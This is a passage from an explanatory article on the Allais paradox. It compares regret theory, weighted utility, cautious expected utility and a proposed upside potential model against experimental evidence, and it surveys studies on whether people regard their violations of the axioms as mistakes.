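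Someone who chose B would have a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had $3,000. Her expected regret would be about 1,620 units, far more than the $200 B adds in expected value, so she chooses A. In the other pair, suppose that a separate draw decides each lottery. If she takes C, there is a 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% chance that it pays nothing while D would have paid $4,000. If she takes D, there is a 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% chance that it pays nothing while C would have paid $3,000. Missing the $4,000 is slightly less likely but about twenty times as painful, so she chooses D.

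The calculation depends on the separate draws, which allow D to win when C loses. Suppose instead that one draw from 100 numbered tickets settles both lotteries, with C winning on tickets 1 to 25 and D on tickets 1 to 20. Both pay nothing on tickets 26 to 100, so there is nothing to regret there, and on the other 25 tickets the choice is the same as between A and B. Anyone who prefers A must therefore prefer C. Regret theory always obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, because results that two options share cancel out.

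Tversky and Kahneman used this property to test the theory. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, so that the same event determined what both options paid:

| Option | Change below 30 | Change from 30 to 35 | Change above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, first pair | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Riskier, first pair | $25,000 | nothing | $75,000 | 32% |
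| Safer, second pair | nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Riskier, second pair | nothing | nothing | $75,000 | 77% |

The pairs differ only in the amount that both options pay if the change is below 30. Regret theory therefore implies the same choice in each pair, yet 53% of the managers took the safer option in the first and the riskier one in the second. Among 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game, 46% did the same. Regret may still contribute to the paradox when the draws are separate, but it can't be the whole explanation.

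Regret theory also gives up transitivity, which the other theories try to keep. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Loomes and Sugden, three options pay the same amounts in a different order. With amounts of $0, $100 and $200 and three equally likely tickets, it looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $0 | $100 | $200 |
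| g | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| h | $100 | $200 | $0 |

Compared with f, option g pays $200 more on one ticket and $100 less on each of the other two. A regret-averse person gives extra weight to the large difference, so she prefers g to f. For the same reason, she prefers h to g and f to h. In a theory where only the probability of each outcome matters, all three are the same lottery.

Koch and colleagues restore transitivity by describing outcomes more fully. They treat getting $3,000 when the alternative would have paid nothing as a different outcome from getting $3,000 when the alternative would have paid $4,000. They prove that preferences over these fuller outcomes can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The Allais pattern then contradicts expected utility theory only if we describe outcomes by money alone.

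### Weighted utility and fanning out

Kenneth MacCrimmon and Soo Hong Chew, who published weighted utility theory in 1979, attach weights to the outcomes themselves. Each outcome x has a utility u(x) and a positive weight g(x), and a lottery is worth

V = Σ P(x)·g(x)·u(x) / Σ P(x)·g(x).

If every outcome has the same weight, the weights cancel, leaving expected utility theory. Suppose instead that winning nothing has a weight of 1 and every prize has a weight of 0.5. Winning nothing then counts double, as it does for a disappointment-averse person with β = 1, and the conditions for the Allais pattern are the same. If utility is again the number of dollars, the person chooses A and D. In the million-dollar choices, the pattern again requires u(5)/u(1) to be between about 1.106 and 1.2.

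Weighted utility has much less psychological basis, since it doesn't explain why winning nothing should get extra weight. Starmer doubts that its weakened independence axiom has much intuitive appeal, and suspects theorists adopted it because it leads to a simple formula.

In the probability triangle, the formula's indifference lines are still straight, but they all pass through a single point outside the triangle instead of being parallel. In the example with double weight on zero, that point is at p₁ = −1 and p₃ = −6, below and to the left of the triangle. The indifference line through A has a slope of 6, and the one through C has a slope of about 3.4. In both pairs, the line joining the two options has a slope of 4, which falls between those two values, so she chooses A in the first pair and rejects C in the second.

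Economists call this fanning out. Machina proposed in 1982 that it underlies violations of independence: people become more averse to risk as the lotteries they face get better, so indifference curves become steeper towards the top left of the triangle. He assumed only that preferences change smoothly, so the curves need not be straight. Near any given lottery, a person then behaves almost like an expected utility maximiser, with a utility function specific to that lottery. This local utility function becomes more concave as the lotteries improve.

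Weighted utility and disappointment aversion agree about the lower part of the triangle but not about the upper part. In the weighted utility example, the lines keep getting steeper, up to a slope of 7 at the corner where the top prize is certain. For the matching disappointment-averse person, the slope rises to 6 at A and then falls back to 3 at that corner, so her lines fan out and then fan in. The slope falls because once a lottery is worth more than $3,000 to her, $3,000 becomes a disappointing outcome, and she minds less about a further chance of getting nothing. Cumulative prospect theory also produces both patterns, with curved lines that differ most from those of expected utility near the edges of the triangle.

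### Cautious expected utility

In a theory that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues published in 2015, a person is unsure how to evaluate risk. She has several utility functions in mind, calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent (the sure amount she would find equally good) under each, and values the lottery at the lowest. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every function, so this caution gives it an advantage over lotteries whose certainty equivalents vary.

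Two utility functions are enough to produce the Allais pattern. Under the first, every dollar up to $3,000 counts fully and every dollar above that counts for a fifth. Under the second, each of the first 500 dollars counts double and every later dollar counts once. The table gives the certainty equivalents:

| Option | First function | Second function | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
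| B | $2,560 | $3,100 | $2,560 |
| C | $750 | $437.50 | $437.50 |
| D | $640 | $450 | $450 |

Someone with only the first function would choose A and C, and someone with only the second would choose B and D. The cautious person uses the first to judge B and the second to judge C and D, so she chooses A and D. The same reasoning applies to the million-dollar choices, where she may take A* if the extra $4 million adds little utility under even one of her functions.

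The theory can't produce the reverse pattern when one of the options is a sure sum. A cautious person takes B over A only if B is worth at least $3,000 under every function. Each function obeys expected utility theory, so each must also rank D at least as high as C, and therefore so must she. The theory's axiom is that if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it remains at least as good after both are mixed with the same third lottery. A sure sum that is better than a lottery may not stay better, because mixing takes away its certainty. The axiom fits the certainty effect well, but in some experiments many people took a gamble over a sure prize and then chose the safer option in the second pair. The theory can explain those choices only as random error.

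Gneezy and colleagues note that cautious expected utility generalises Gul's theory for positive β. It too can explain the effect of stakes.

### What happens when two equally good lotteries are mixed

Suppose a person finds a sure $2,270 exactly as good as B. If she maximises expected utility, she will find a coin toss between the two exactly as good as either. This property is called betweenness, and it requires only that if P ~ Q, then any mixture of P and Q is equally good. Several of the other theories keep betweenness even though they give up independence. In the triangle, betweenness makes the indifference curves straight but not necessarily parallel.

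Weighted utility and disappointment aversion both keep betweenness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so does regret theory for statistically independent lotteries. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory violate it. With the 1992 median parameters, cumulative prospect theory predicts that the same person dislikes mixing in one part of the triangle and likes it in another. The coin toss between $2,270 and B is worth only about $2,140 because, unlike the certain $2,270, it has a 10% chance of paying nothing, and the weighting function is steep near certainty. But a coin toss between D and an equally good 25% chance of $3,535 is worth about $891, while each lottery on its own is worth about $868.

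Cautious expected utility allows people to like mixing lotteries but never to dislike it. If two lotteries are both worth $1,000, each is worth at least $1,000 under every utility function. A mixture's value under each function lies between the values of its parts, so the mixture must also be worth at least $1,000.

The common ratio and common consequence effects differ only by how much a person likes a blend of the sure sum and the gamble, so any theory with betweenness predicts effects of equal size. In the million-dollar version, for example, a disappointment-averse person with β = 1 gives up a sure $1 million if $5 million is worth more than 1.2 times as much to her. This threshold is the same whether the alternative is B* or the simple gamble G, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11. For someone who follows the 1992 weighting function, $5 million must be worth 1.38 times as much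 as $1 million for her to accept G and 1.47 times as much for her to accept B*, so her common consequence effect is larger than her common ratio effect.

| Theory | Axiom relaxed | Value of a mixture of two equally good lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | none | the same |
| Prospect theory (1979) | independence, and stochastic dominance unless people edit out the dominated option | higher or lower, depending on the weights |
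| Rank-dependent utility, cumulative prospect theory | independence, when replacing a shared outcome changes how the outcomes rank | lower if w steepens throughout, higher if w flattens throughout, and either if w is steep at both ends |
| Disappointment aversion | independence, but not betweenness | the same |
| Regret theory | transitivity | the same, if the lotteries are statistically independent |
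| Weighted utility | independence, but not betweenness | the same |
| Cautious expected utility | independence, except when the lottery is at least as good as the sure sum | the same or higher |
| Machina's smooth preferences | independence | higher, lower or the same |

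## How well do those theories predict other choices?

Theorists designed most of these rival theories to explain a few famous problems, and experimenters have often tested them on the same problems. McGranaghan and colleagues found that 48 of the 143 common ratio experiments compiled by Blavatskyy and colleagues use the same odds as the $3,000 choices. Of the 81 common consequence experiments, 34 use the same odds as the million-dollar choices.

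Both effects are weaker at odds other than the famous ones. Each effect is measured here as the share of people showing the Allais pattern minus the share showing the reverse. The common ratio effect averages 30 percentage points at the famous odds and 19 points elsewhere. The common consequence effect averages 17 points at Allais's own odds and −3 points at others, where the reverse pattern is slightly more common.

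### Three linked choices at twenty sets of odds

To explore the other odds, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 people aged 18 to 31 for an online experiment. Each problem had three linked choices, like those in their $27 example. Choice 1 was between a sure sum and a gamble, choice 2 was between the sure sum and a blend of that sum and the gamble, and choice 3 was between scaled-down versions of the sure sum and the gamble. The researchers relied mainly on valuation tasks, in which participants stated, for each choice, the top prize that would make them indifferent between the two options. These tasks avoid one kind of distortion from choice noise, but they also have critics.

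An expected utility maximiser names the same prize in all three choices. Someone who cares only about expected value always names $30, because the researchers set the sure sum at $30 times the chance of winning in choice 1.

In the $27 problem, the average tipping points were about $40 in choice 1, $35 in choice 2 and $34 in choice 3. If the top prize were $35, someone with these tipping points would take the sure $27 in choice 1, be almost indifferent in choice 2, and take the riskier option in choice 3. That person would show a clear common ratio effect, but a common consequence effect of less than $1.

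The experiment covered four values of p, the chance of the top prize in choice 1, and five values of r, the factor that scales the chances down. The table gives average tipping points for seven of the 20 combinations. The last three columns are choice 1 minus choice 3, choice 2 minus choice 3, and choice 1 minus choice 2. A negative difference means the reverse of the named effect.

| p | r | Sure sum | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Common ratio effect | Common consequence effect | Liking for the blend |
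|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $27 | $40.37 | $35.20 | $34.37 | $6.00 | $0.83 | $5.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | $27 | $39.42 | $38.71 | $35.20 | $4.22 | $3.51 | $0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | $24 | $42.18 | $39.37 | $35.92 | $6.26 | $3.45 | $2.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $15 | $38.57 | $29.17 | $34.00 | $4.57 | −$4.83 | $9.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | $9 | $36.78 | $23.83 | $31.10 | $5.68 | −$7.27 | $12.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | $9 | $37.38 | $30.17 | $38.23 | −$0.85 | −$8.06 | $7.21 |
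| 0.9 | 0.8 | $27 | $38.32 | $39.48 | $37.87 | $0.45 | $1.61 | −$1.16 |

Near the famous odds, where p is high and r is low, both classic effects generally appear. At other odds, they don't always appear together. The common ratio effect depends mainly on r, averaging about $6 when r is 0.1 and vanishing when r is 0.5 or more. The common consequence effect depends mainly on p and reverses when p is 0.5 or 0.3. Across much of the range, people show a modest common ratio effect and a reversed common consequence effect, and they like the blend.

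The fifth row shows how odd this combination is. Participants wanted a top prize of about $37 before they would give up a sure $9 for a 30% chance of winning it. But they would also give up the sure $9 for a 90% chance of $9, a 3% chance of about $24 and a 7% chance of nothing, which is worth only about $8.80 on average. So they were cautious about the gamble on its own, but slightly risk-seeking when it was mixed with a 90% chance of $9.

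The same people also made ordinary choices between options, with top prizes set so that distortions from noise would roughly cancel out, and the same average patterns appeared. Still, the answers to choice 2 should be treated with some caution. In the $9 problem, raising the top prize by $10 adds only 30 cents to the blend's expected value, so a careless answer costs very little. The researchers also paid only one participant in five, for one of 46 decisions, so a "sure" sum in any one choice had a 1 in 230 chance of being paid. Gneezy and colleagues warn that this could weaken the appeal of certainty.

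### Why the leading theories miss this combination

A person can show both a common ratio effect and a reversed common consequence effect only if they strongly prefer a blend of a gamble and an equally good sure amount to either one alone. Disappointment aversion and weighted utility rule out this preference because they keep betweenness. Cautious expected utility allows people to prefer some blends, but not this one. If a gamble is as good as a sure $9, at least one of the person's utility functions values it at $9, and that function also values every blend of the two at $9. A cautious person goes by the lowest value across their functions, so no blend can be worth more than $9 to them.

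Cumulative prospect theory allows people to like the blend, but its usual weighting function predicts the wrong common consequence effect. In the $9 problem, choosing the blend in choice 2 lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 93%, and choosing the riskier option in choice 3 lowers it from 10% to 3%. Both drops are seven percentage points, but Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give the first a weight of 0.24 and the second 0.09. The theory therefore predicts more caution in choice 2 than in choice 3, with tipping points of about $33, $36 and $18 for choices 1, 2 and 3. The actual averages were $37, $24 and $31.

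McGranaghan and colleagues also fitted the theory to the 60 average tipping points from their 20 combinations. With the standard one-parameter weighting function, it did worse than predicting the overall average every time. A much more flexible version, with eight adjustable parameters, explained 25% of the variation.

### How much individuals differ

These averages hide large differences between people. Each of the three measures can be positive, zero or negative, which gives 27 combinations. The most common combination is the one that dominates the averages, but it makes up only 14.6% of observations. Another 21% show both classic effects, and that share rises to 29% near the famous odds.

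Noise accounts for some of this variety. About 26% of observations fall into combinations that no transitive preferences could produce. Because participants answered some questions twice, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation came from stable differences between people, which was roughly half for the tipping points but only 25% to 31% for the gaps between those points. When the researchers simulated the same population without noise, four combinations covered about 73% of cases. Some of the four include a common consequence effect and the others include its reverse, so no theory that gives everyone the same kind of preference can fit the whole group.

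### The upside potential model

Since no leading theory fits, McGranaghan and colleagues propose a new one, in which people care about their chance of winning something as well as how good the winnings are. A lottery's score is

V = Σ P(x)·u(x) + (chance of winning something) × Σ P(x)·k(x),

where the second sum covers only the winning outcomes and k(x) measures the "upside" of prize x. The first term is ordinary expected utility. Multiplying the chance of winning by the upside makes the second term more sensitive to risk.

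For example, suppose that u is simply the number of dollars, k($15) is 31 and k($32) is 99, which are close to values on one of the curves the researchers fitted. With p = 0.5, r = 0.2 and a top prize of $32, the options score as follows:

| Option | Expected value | Chance of winning | Upside, Σ P(x)·k(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 for sure | 15.0 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 46.0 |
| 50% chance of $32 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 40.8 |
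| 80% chance of $15, 10% chance of $32 | 15.2 | 0.9 | 34.7 | 46.4 |
| 20% chance of $15 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 4.24 |
| 10% chance of $32 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.19 |

The person prefers the sure $15 to the gamble because the gamble halves her chance of winning anything. But she likes the blend better than either, because it gives her some chance at a larger prize and lowers her chance of winning anything by only 10 percentage points. When the chances are scaled down, she narrowly prefers the safer option again. Choosing the blend in choice 2 and the safer option in choice 3 is the reverse of the common consequence effect.

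A version of the model with five adjustable parameters explains 76% of the variation in the average tipping points, three times as much as the eight-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory. But the comparison gives the new model an advantage, because the researchers devised it after seeing these data and have not tested it on new data.

They also acknowledge several gaps in the model. It does not specify what counts as winning when every prize is positive, and it has no counterpart for losses. The upside of $30 may be very different in a small experiment than when thousands are at stake, so the fitted curve can't predict the million-dollar choices. The model also has trouble explaining Kahneman and Tversky's choices between gambles on 3,000 and 6,000 pounds with equal expected values. Most people switched to the larger prize when the chances of winning were tiny. The model can explain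 this only if the utility of money rises faster and faster as the prize grows, which is the opposite of what economists usually assume.

### Attraction to certainty, or aversion to nothing?

The upside potential model treats winning nothing as special. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty*, suggest that the paradox arises from a "zero effect", meaning that people hate the possibility of getting nothing. We can't separate this from the certainty effect using the famous problems, because the sure sum is the only one of the four options in each problem that is certain and the only one that always pays something.

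To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the odds of the million-dollar choices but varied the outcome that both options share. The safer option gave an 11% chance of $8, and the riskier one gave a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing. Otherwise both paid the shared outcome, which had an 89% chance. Participants made six such choices:

| Shared outcome | Certainty effect predicts | Zero effect predicts |
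|---|---|---|
| Nothing | riskier option | riskier option |
| $8 | safer option | safer option |
| $5, $10, $16 or $20 | riskier option | safer option |

Of the 96 participants, 13 (14%) gave all six answers that the zero effect predicts, and none gave all six that the certainty effect predicts. If people had chosen at random, each pattern would have appeared once or twice. The zero effect was about as common with real money as with hypothetical money. In further tests, the researchers replaced some zero outcomes with $1, and the results suggested that people respond to zero itself and not just to any small payment.

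This is good evidence against a certainty effect that applies only when an option has a single guaranteed outcome. It is not evidence against cumulative prospect theory, which predicts the same six answers as the zero effect with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. Whenever the shared outcome is more than nothing, the riskier option lowers the chance of getting some money from 100% to 99%. The theory's weighting function is steep between those two probabilities, so the drop counts heavily whether the safer option pays one fixed sum or one of two possible sums.

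Thirteen people are also a small sample on which to base a general theory. Aversion to zero does not fit the 2026 results well. In the $9 problem, participants could have avoided any risk of getting nothing, but on average they accepted a 7% risk for a small chance of a modest prize.

### How much does expected utility still describe?

Expected utility describes many choices about as well as its rivals do. Even in the zero effect experiment, 52% of participants answered all six questions consistently with the theory, although the experiment may have missed some violations because it used prizes as close as $8 and $10.

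*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the theory's main axioms together, rather than independence alone. In the experiment, 168 students each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Only one asset would pay out each time, and all three were equally likely to do so. The prices changed every round, and students were paid for one round that the computer picked at random.

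Choices like these can contradict each other. If a student buys one portfolio when she could have afforded a second, and later buys the second when the first would have cost less, no single ranking of portfolios explains both purchases. Choices can also violate stochastic dominance. In a simpler case, two assets are equally likely to pay out and cost $1 and $2 a unit. One unit of the cheaper asset and two of the more expensive one cost $5. Two units of the cheaper asset and one of the more expensive one cost $4 and give the same chances of the same payoffs, so anyone who buys the $5 portfolio wastes a dollar.

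Dembo and colleagues scored each student's choices by asking how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. A score of 0.95 means that a 5% cut is enough, so the student wasted at most about 5% of her money through inconsistency. They calculated the score under three increasingly strict requirements:

| The choices must fit | Share of students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
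| some consistent ranking of portfolios | 63.1% |
| a consistent ranking that also respects stochastic dominance | 28.0% |
| expected utility | 16.1% |

Rank-dependent utility, disappointment aversion and weighted utility all respect dominance, so none of them can score higher than the second requirement allows. The average score was 0.875 under that requirement and 0.852 under expected utility. On average, giving up independence could account for only about 2 more percentage points of the budget, and no theory that respects dominance could explain the remaining 12-plus points. For 85% of students, this unexplained part was larger than the part that giving up independence could account for.

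Regret theory doesn't explain the inconsistent choices either, even though it allows circular preferences. Every student who chose inconsistently contradicted herself about at least one pair of portfolios, which a person with complete preferences wouldn't do, even if those preferences were circular.

Some of the unexplained part is probably carelessness, since a misplaced click can count as a violation of dominance. But random error around an arbitrary preference would not have kept the students so close to expected utility. Simulated people who respected dominance as much as the students did, but otherwise chose at random, departed further from expected utility.

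However, the design gives the rival theories few chances to predict better than expected utility. With three equally likely assets, the probability of receiving at least a given amount can only be a third, two thirds or one. The students never faced a 1% risk of losing a near-certain prize or a choice between two unlikely prizes, which is where the Allais pattern usually appears. In a smaller dataset of 46 people, who faced two outcomes that were not equally likely, violations of independence were about as important as violations of the more basic requirements.

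In a second analysis of the same students' choices, Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay tested how well specific formulas predict them. They found, according to Dembo and colleagues, that expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in the average student's choices and its rivals captured 85.2%.

The rival theories improve more on expected utility when people do not know the probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching experiment with 154 people who knew the probability of only one of the three outcomes. Their choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those of the students who knew all three. Only 28.6% scored above 0.9 under expected utility, but 50% did under the better of two less restrictive models for each person, one of which allows for a dislike of unknown probabilities.

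## Do people regard these choices as mistakes?

Savage's answers to Allais had broken his own theory. He later reversed one of his preferences and wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think the original choices were a mistake, and philosophers still argue over who was right. But experimenters can show other people that their choices conflict with the theory and see whether they change them. If most people do, as Savage did, the Allais pattern is a poor guide to what they want, but if most stand by their choices, it may reflect a real preference.

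### Arguing with people about their answers

In an early experiment, published in 1968, MacCrimmon gave people problems designed to make them break the theory's principles, discussed their answers with them and let them change their minds. Nielsen and Rehbeck, who describe the experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), warn that people may change their answers out of embarrassment when an expert explains a rule they have broken.

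In 1974 Tversky and another psychologist, Paul Slovic, gave 29 people hypothetical choices of the kind Allais devised. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for the Allais pattern. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common response.

Almost fifty years later, researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. Each person made two linked choices. In each choice, 75 of the 100 lottery tickets paid the same amount under both options. Participants then read one argument against the way they had chosen, and chose again.

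| First answers | People | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the sure-thing principle | 87 | 54 obeyed it again, 31 showed the Allais pattern, 2 showed the reverse |
| Broke the sure-thing principle | 60 | 32 obeyed it, 28 broke it again |

The number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61, but more of them followed the Allais pattern. At first, that pattern and its reverse were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 showed the reverse.

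Each argument persuaded a large minority of the people who read it. The argument for the Allais pattern persuaded 31 of the 87 people who had at first obeyed the principle, or 36%. The argument for obeying the principle persuaded only 16 people, but far fewer read it. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people showed the Allais pattern at first, so between 38% and 48% of them were persuaded. The larger number of switches to the Allais pattern therefore doesn't show that Allais won the argument.

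People who began with the reverse pattern were more likely to give it up. There were between 18 and 27 of them, and 16 switched to obeying the principle. Perhaps more of their first answers were slips, or perhaps they couldn't think of a reason for them, whereas someone who shows the Allais pattern can say she wanted to be sure of a prize.

### Adopting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the embarrassment. Before participants had broken any rules, they were asked which ones they wanted to follow. The participants were 110 people at Ohio State University, mostly students.

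Participants first saw diagrams of rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether it should make a choice for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. The rules included six axioms:

- transitivity
- stochastic dominance
- independence
- branch independence, which says that replacing an outcome that both options share must not change the choice between them
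- consistency, which says that a person should choose the same way each time she faces the same problem
- independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed

They also included the opposite of each axiom and six meaningless rules. The opposite of independence, for example, picks the mixture that contains the lottery the person has just rejected.

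Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, mostly taken from problems that had produced violations before. Whenever a participant's choices conflicted with a rule she had adopted, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine her pay.

In the abstract, 83% of participants adopted the independence axiom, and only 14% adopted its opposite. Yet 75% of those who adopted independence later broke it at least once. Across the six axioms, participants resolved 47% of 468 conflicts by changing their choices and 13% by dropping the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

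The simpler rules raise that average considerably. Participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency and 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but only 34% of conflicts with independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment on independence with 500 people. The table shows how participants dealt with each conflict.

| Rule the participant had adopted | Conflicts | Left the conflict alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
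|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

If people revised their choices because they found the independence axiom convincing, they should have been much less willing to revise them to fit its opposite. In the laboratory they were less willing, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Online there was no difference. The axiom does appeal to people, since 75% of online participants adopted it and only 25% adopted its opposite. But once they had adopted either rule, they treated conflicts with it in the same way. Some people therefore seem to have revised their choices to go along with a rule they had already picked. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the weaker results online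 to noisier answers and lower attention.

The format may also have kept some people from noticing the conflict. The diagrams presented independence as a rule about mixtures, while the lottery questions listed only final probabilities, so someone could sincerely accept the rule without seeing that it applied to her answers. Participants were least likely to resolve conflicts between their choices and the three axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck explained using mixtures. The experiment can't separate disagreement with those axioms from difficulty understanding them.

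### Breaking independence into smaller steps

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to make the conflicts obvious. They divided the independence axiom into six steps, each of which says that a person should choose the same way when she sees a choice in two slightly different forms. They tested these steps on 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement.

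One step is the reduction of compound lotteries. With one set of amounts, students compared two investments that determined their yearly income after age 65. In the staged version, the safer investment gave an even chance of $150,000 or a coin toss between $108,000 and $52,000. In the simple version, it gave a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The riskier investment replaced the $150,000 with a coin toss between $225,000 and $108,000. Of the 237 students who took part in two sessions, 26% initially chose differently in the two versions.

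The researchers then showed students both answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought they should choose the same way could change either answer. As a check, the researchers also asked about some pairs in which the student's answers already agreed. Students who attended both sessions changed an answer in 46% of the conflicting pairs and 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. By the end of the second session, conflicts had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Random choice would produce conflicts in 50%.

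The check shows that students did not change their answers simply because someone asked about them again. They may still have responded to hints about what the researchers wanted, because the screen told them whether their two answers differed. The researchers tried to limit such hints by always offering the option of keeping both answers.

Reconsidering did not reduce conflicts for one of the six steps. In that step, students saw a choice on its own and then the same choice next to a greyed-out picture of events that could have happened but had not. Many continued to choose differently in the two cases, which Benjamin and colleagues connect with regret. The six steps lead to independence only if a person accepts all of them, so someone who cares about what might have been can find the other five obvious and still reject independence.

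The study did not include an Allais problem. Every chance was 25%, 50% or 100%, and every outcome left the student with an income. The results therefore show how people react to the reasoning behind independence, but not whether they would give up the Allais pattern.

### Why a later experiment found mostly deliberate violations

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and reached the opposite conclusion. Their main sample was 237 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. They tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two lotteries with the same probabilities alike. They did not test the full independence axiom, but branch independence is the rule that people break when they choose A* and D*.

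A violation counted as a mistake if the person finally endorsed the axiom and changed her choices to fit it. It counted as intentional if she finally declined the axiom and still broke it. With four axioms and 237 people, there were 948 cases to classify. In 59% of them, neither the person's first choices nor her final choices violated the axiom, and in 16% her behaviour was ambiguous. Of the 240 clear violations, 70% were intentional. For branch independence, the percentages correspond to 58 intentional violations and 6 mistakes.

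Herweg and colleagues could classify 107 of the 237 people unambiguously. Of these, 26 never broke an axiom, 26 broke one or more only by mistake, and 55 did so only intentionally. They report this last group as 52% of the people they could classify, but it is 23% of the full sample, because more than half of the participants mixed the two kinds of violation or behaved ambiguously.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had adopted an axiom before breaking it, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom:

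| Axiom | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only people who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Herweg and colleagues also removed the opposite and meaningless rules, because an absurd alternative can make an ordinary axiom look attractive. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Only 40% of their participants initially endorsed branch independence, compared with 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's. In the revision stage, participants reviewed all the choices related to an axiom at once, including those that already fitted it.

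Another change showed which numbered tickets paid which prize, so that people could see when they might regret a choice. In one problem, an option with a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9 dominated another with the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. But on 20 of the 100 tickets, the better option paid nothing while the worse one paid €30. Someone who feared that regret might deliberately take the worse option. The display does not explain the overall result, though. Another 112 people saw plain lists of prizes and probabilities, and 87% of their clear violations of branch independence were still intentional. None of these 112 people chose a dominated lottery.

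Some of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional may be accidental. Declining a choice assistant shows only that a person would rather choose for herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck noted that someone who agrees with an axiom and expects to follow it anyway has no particular reason to let an assistant apply it for her. If she then breaks the axiom by accident and changes nothing in the revision stage, Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the axiom from the start and never changed her mind. Their 70% figure therefore probably overstates how often people deliberately reject an axiom, though counting only people who first endorsed it would probably understate this.

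### Are the gambles just too hard to evaluate?

A person might stand by a choice because she has misjudged the options and doesn't know it. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. This covers more than mistakes, because a shortcut that saves effort may be sensible and still lead to a choice that a better calculator could improve. The definition does not let an outsider overrule the person's aims. If she understands the options and picks the one she likes best, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove she should have wanted something else.

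In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea looked for choices people could improve on by taking the risk out of gambles. Option B, for example, would become a set of 100 tickets, 80 marked $4,000 and 20 marked zero. The experimenter would pay the average of all the tickets, a certain $3,200, instead of drawing one. Anyone who prefers a sure $3,000 has made an error that dislike of risk can't explain.

Oprea found that people's errors in tasks without risk resembled their choices between real gambles, both on average and for individuals. He concluded that the patterns prospect theory was designed to explain probably come from difficulty evaluating the options, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences. If he is right, many people who choose A and D may be struggling to combine probabilities and prizes.

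Bernheim and colleagues tested this reasoning in several experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online made choices such as one between $25 for sure and an 80% chance of $30, and another between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. In the riskless version of the first choice, every ticket for the second option paid 80% of $30, so the choice was between $25 and $24.

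The researchers measured the common ratio effect for real gambles as the share of people who chose the safer option in the first kind of choice minus the share who did so when the probabilities were a fifth as large. They did the same calculation for the riskless versions, where any difference must come from errors.

| Experiment or group | Real gambles (percentage points) | Riskless versions (percentage points) |
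|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no check of understanding before choosing | 17 | 14 |
| Main experiment, participants listed each option's chances and payments before choosing | 15 | 6 |
| 300 new people, with reminders that riskless tasks involved no risk | 14 | 8 |
| 600 new people, format closer to Oprea's | 14 | 4 |
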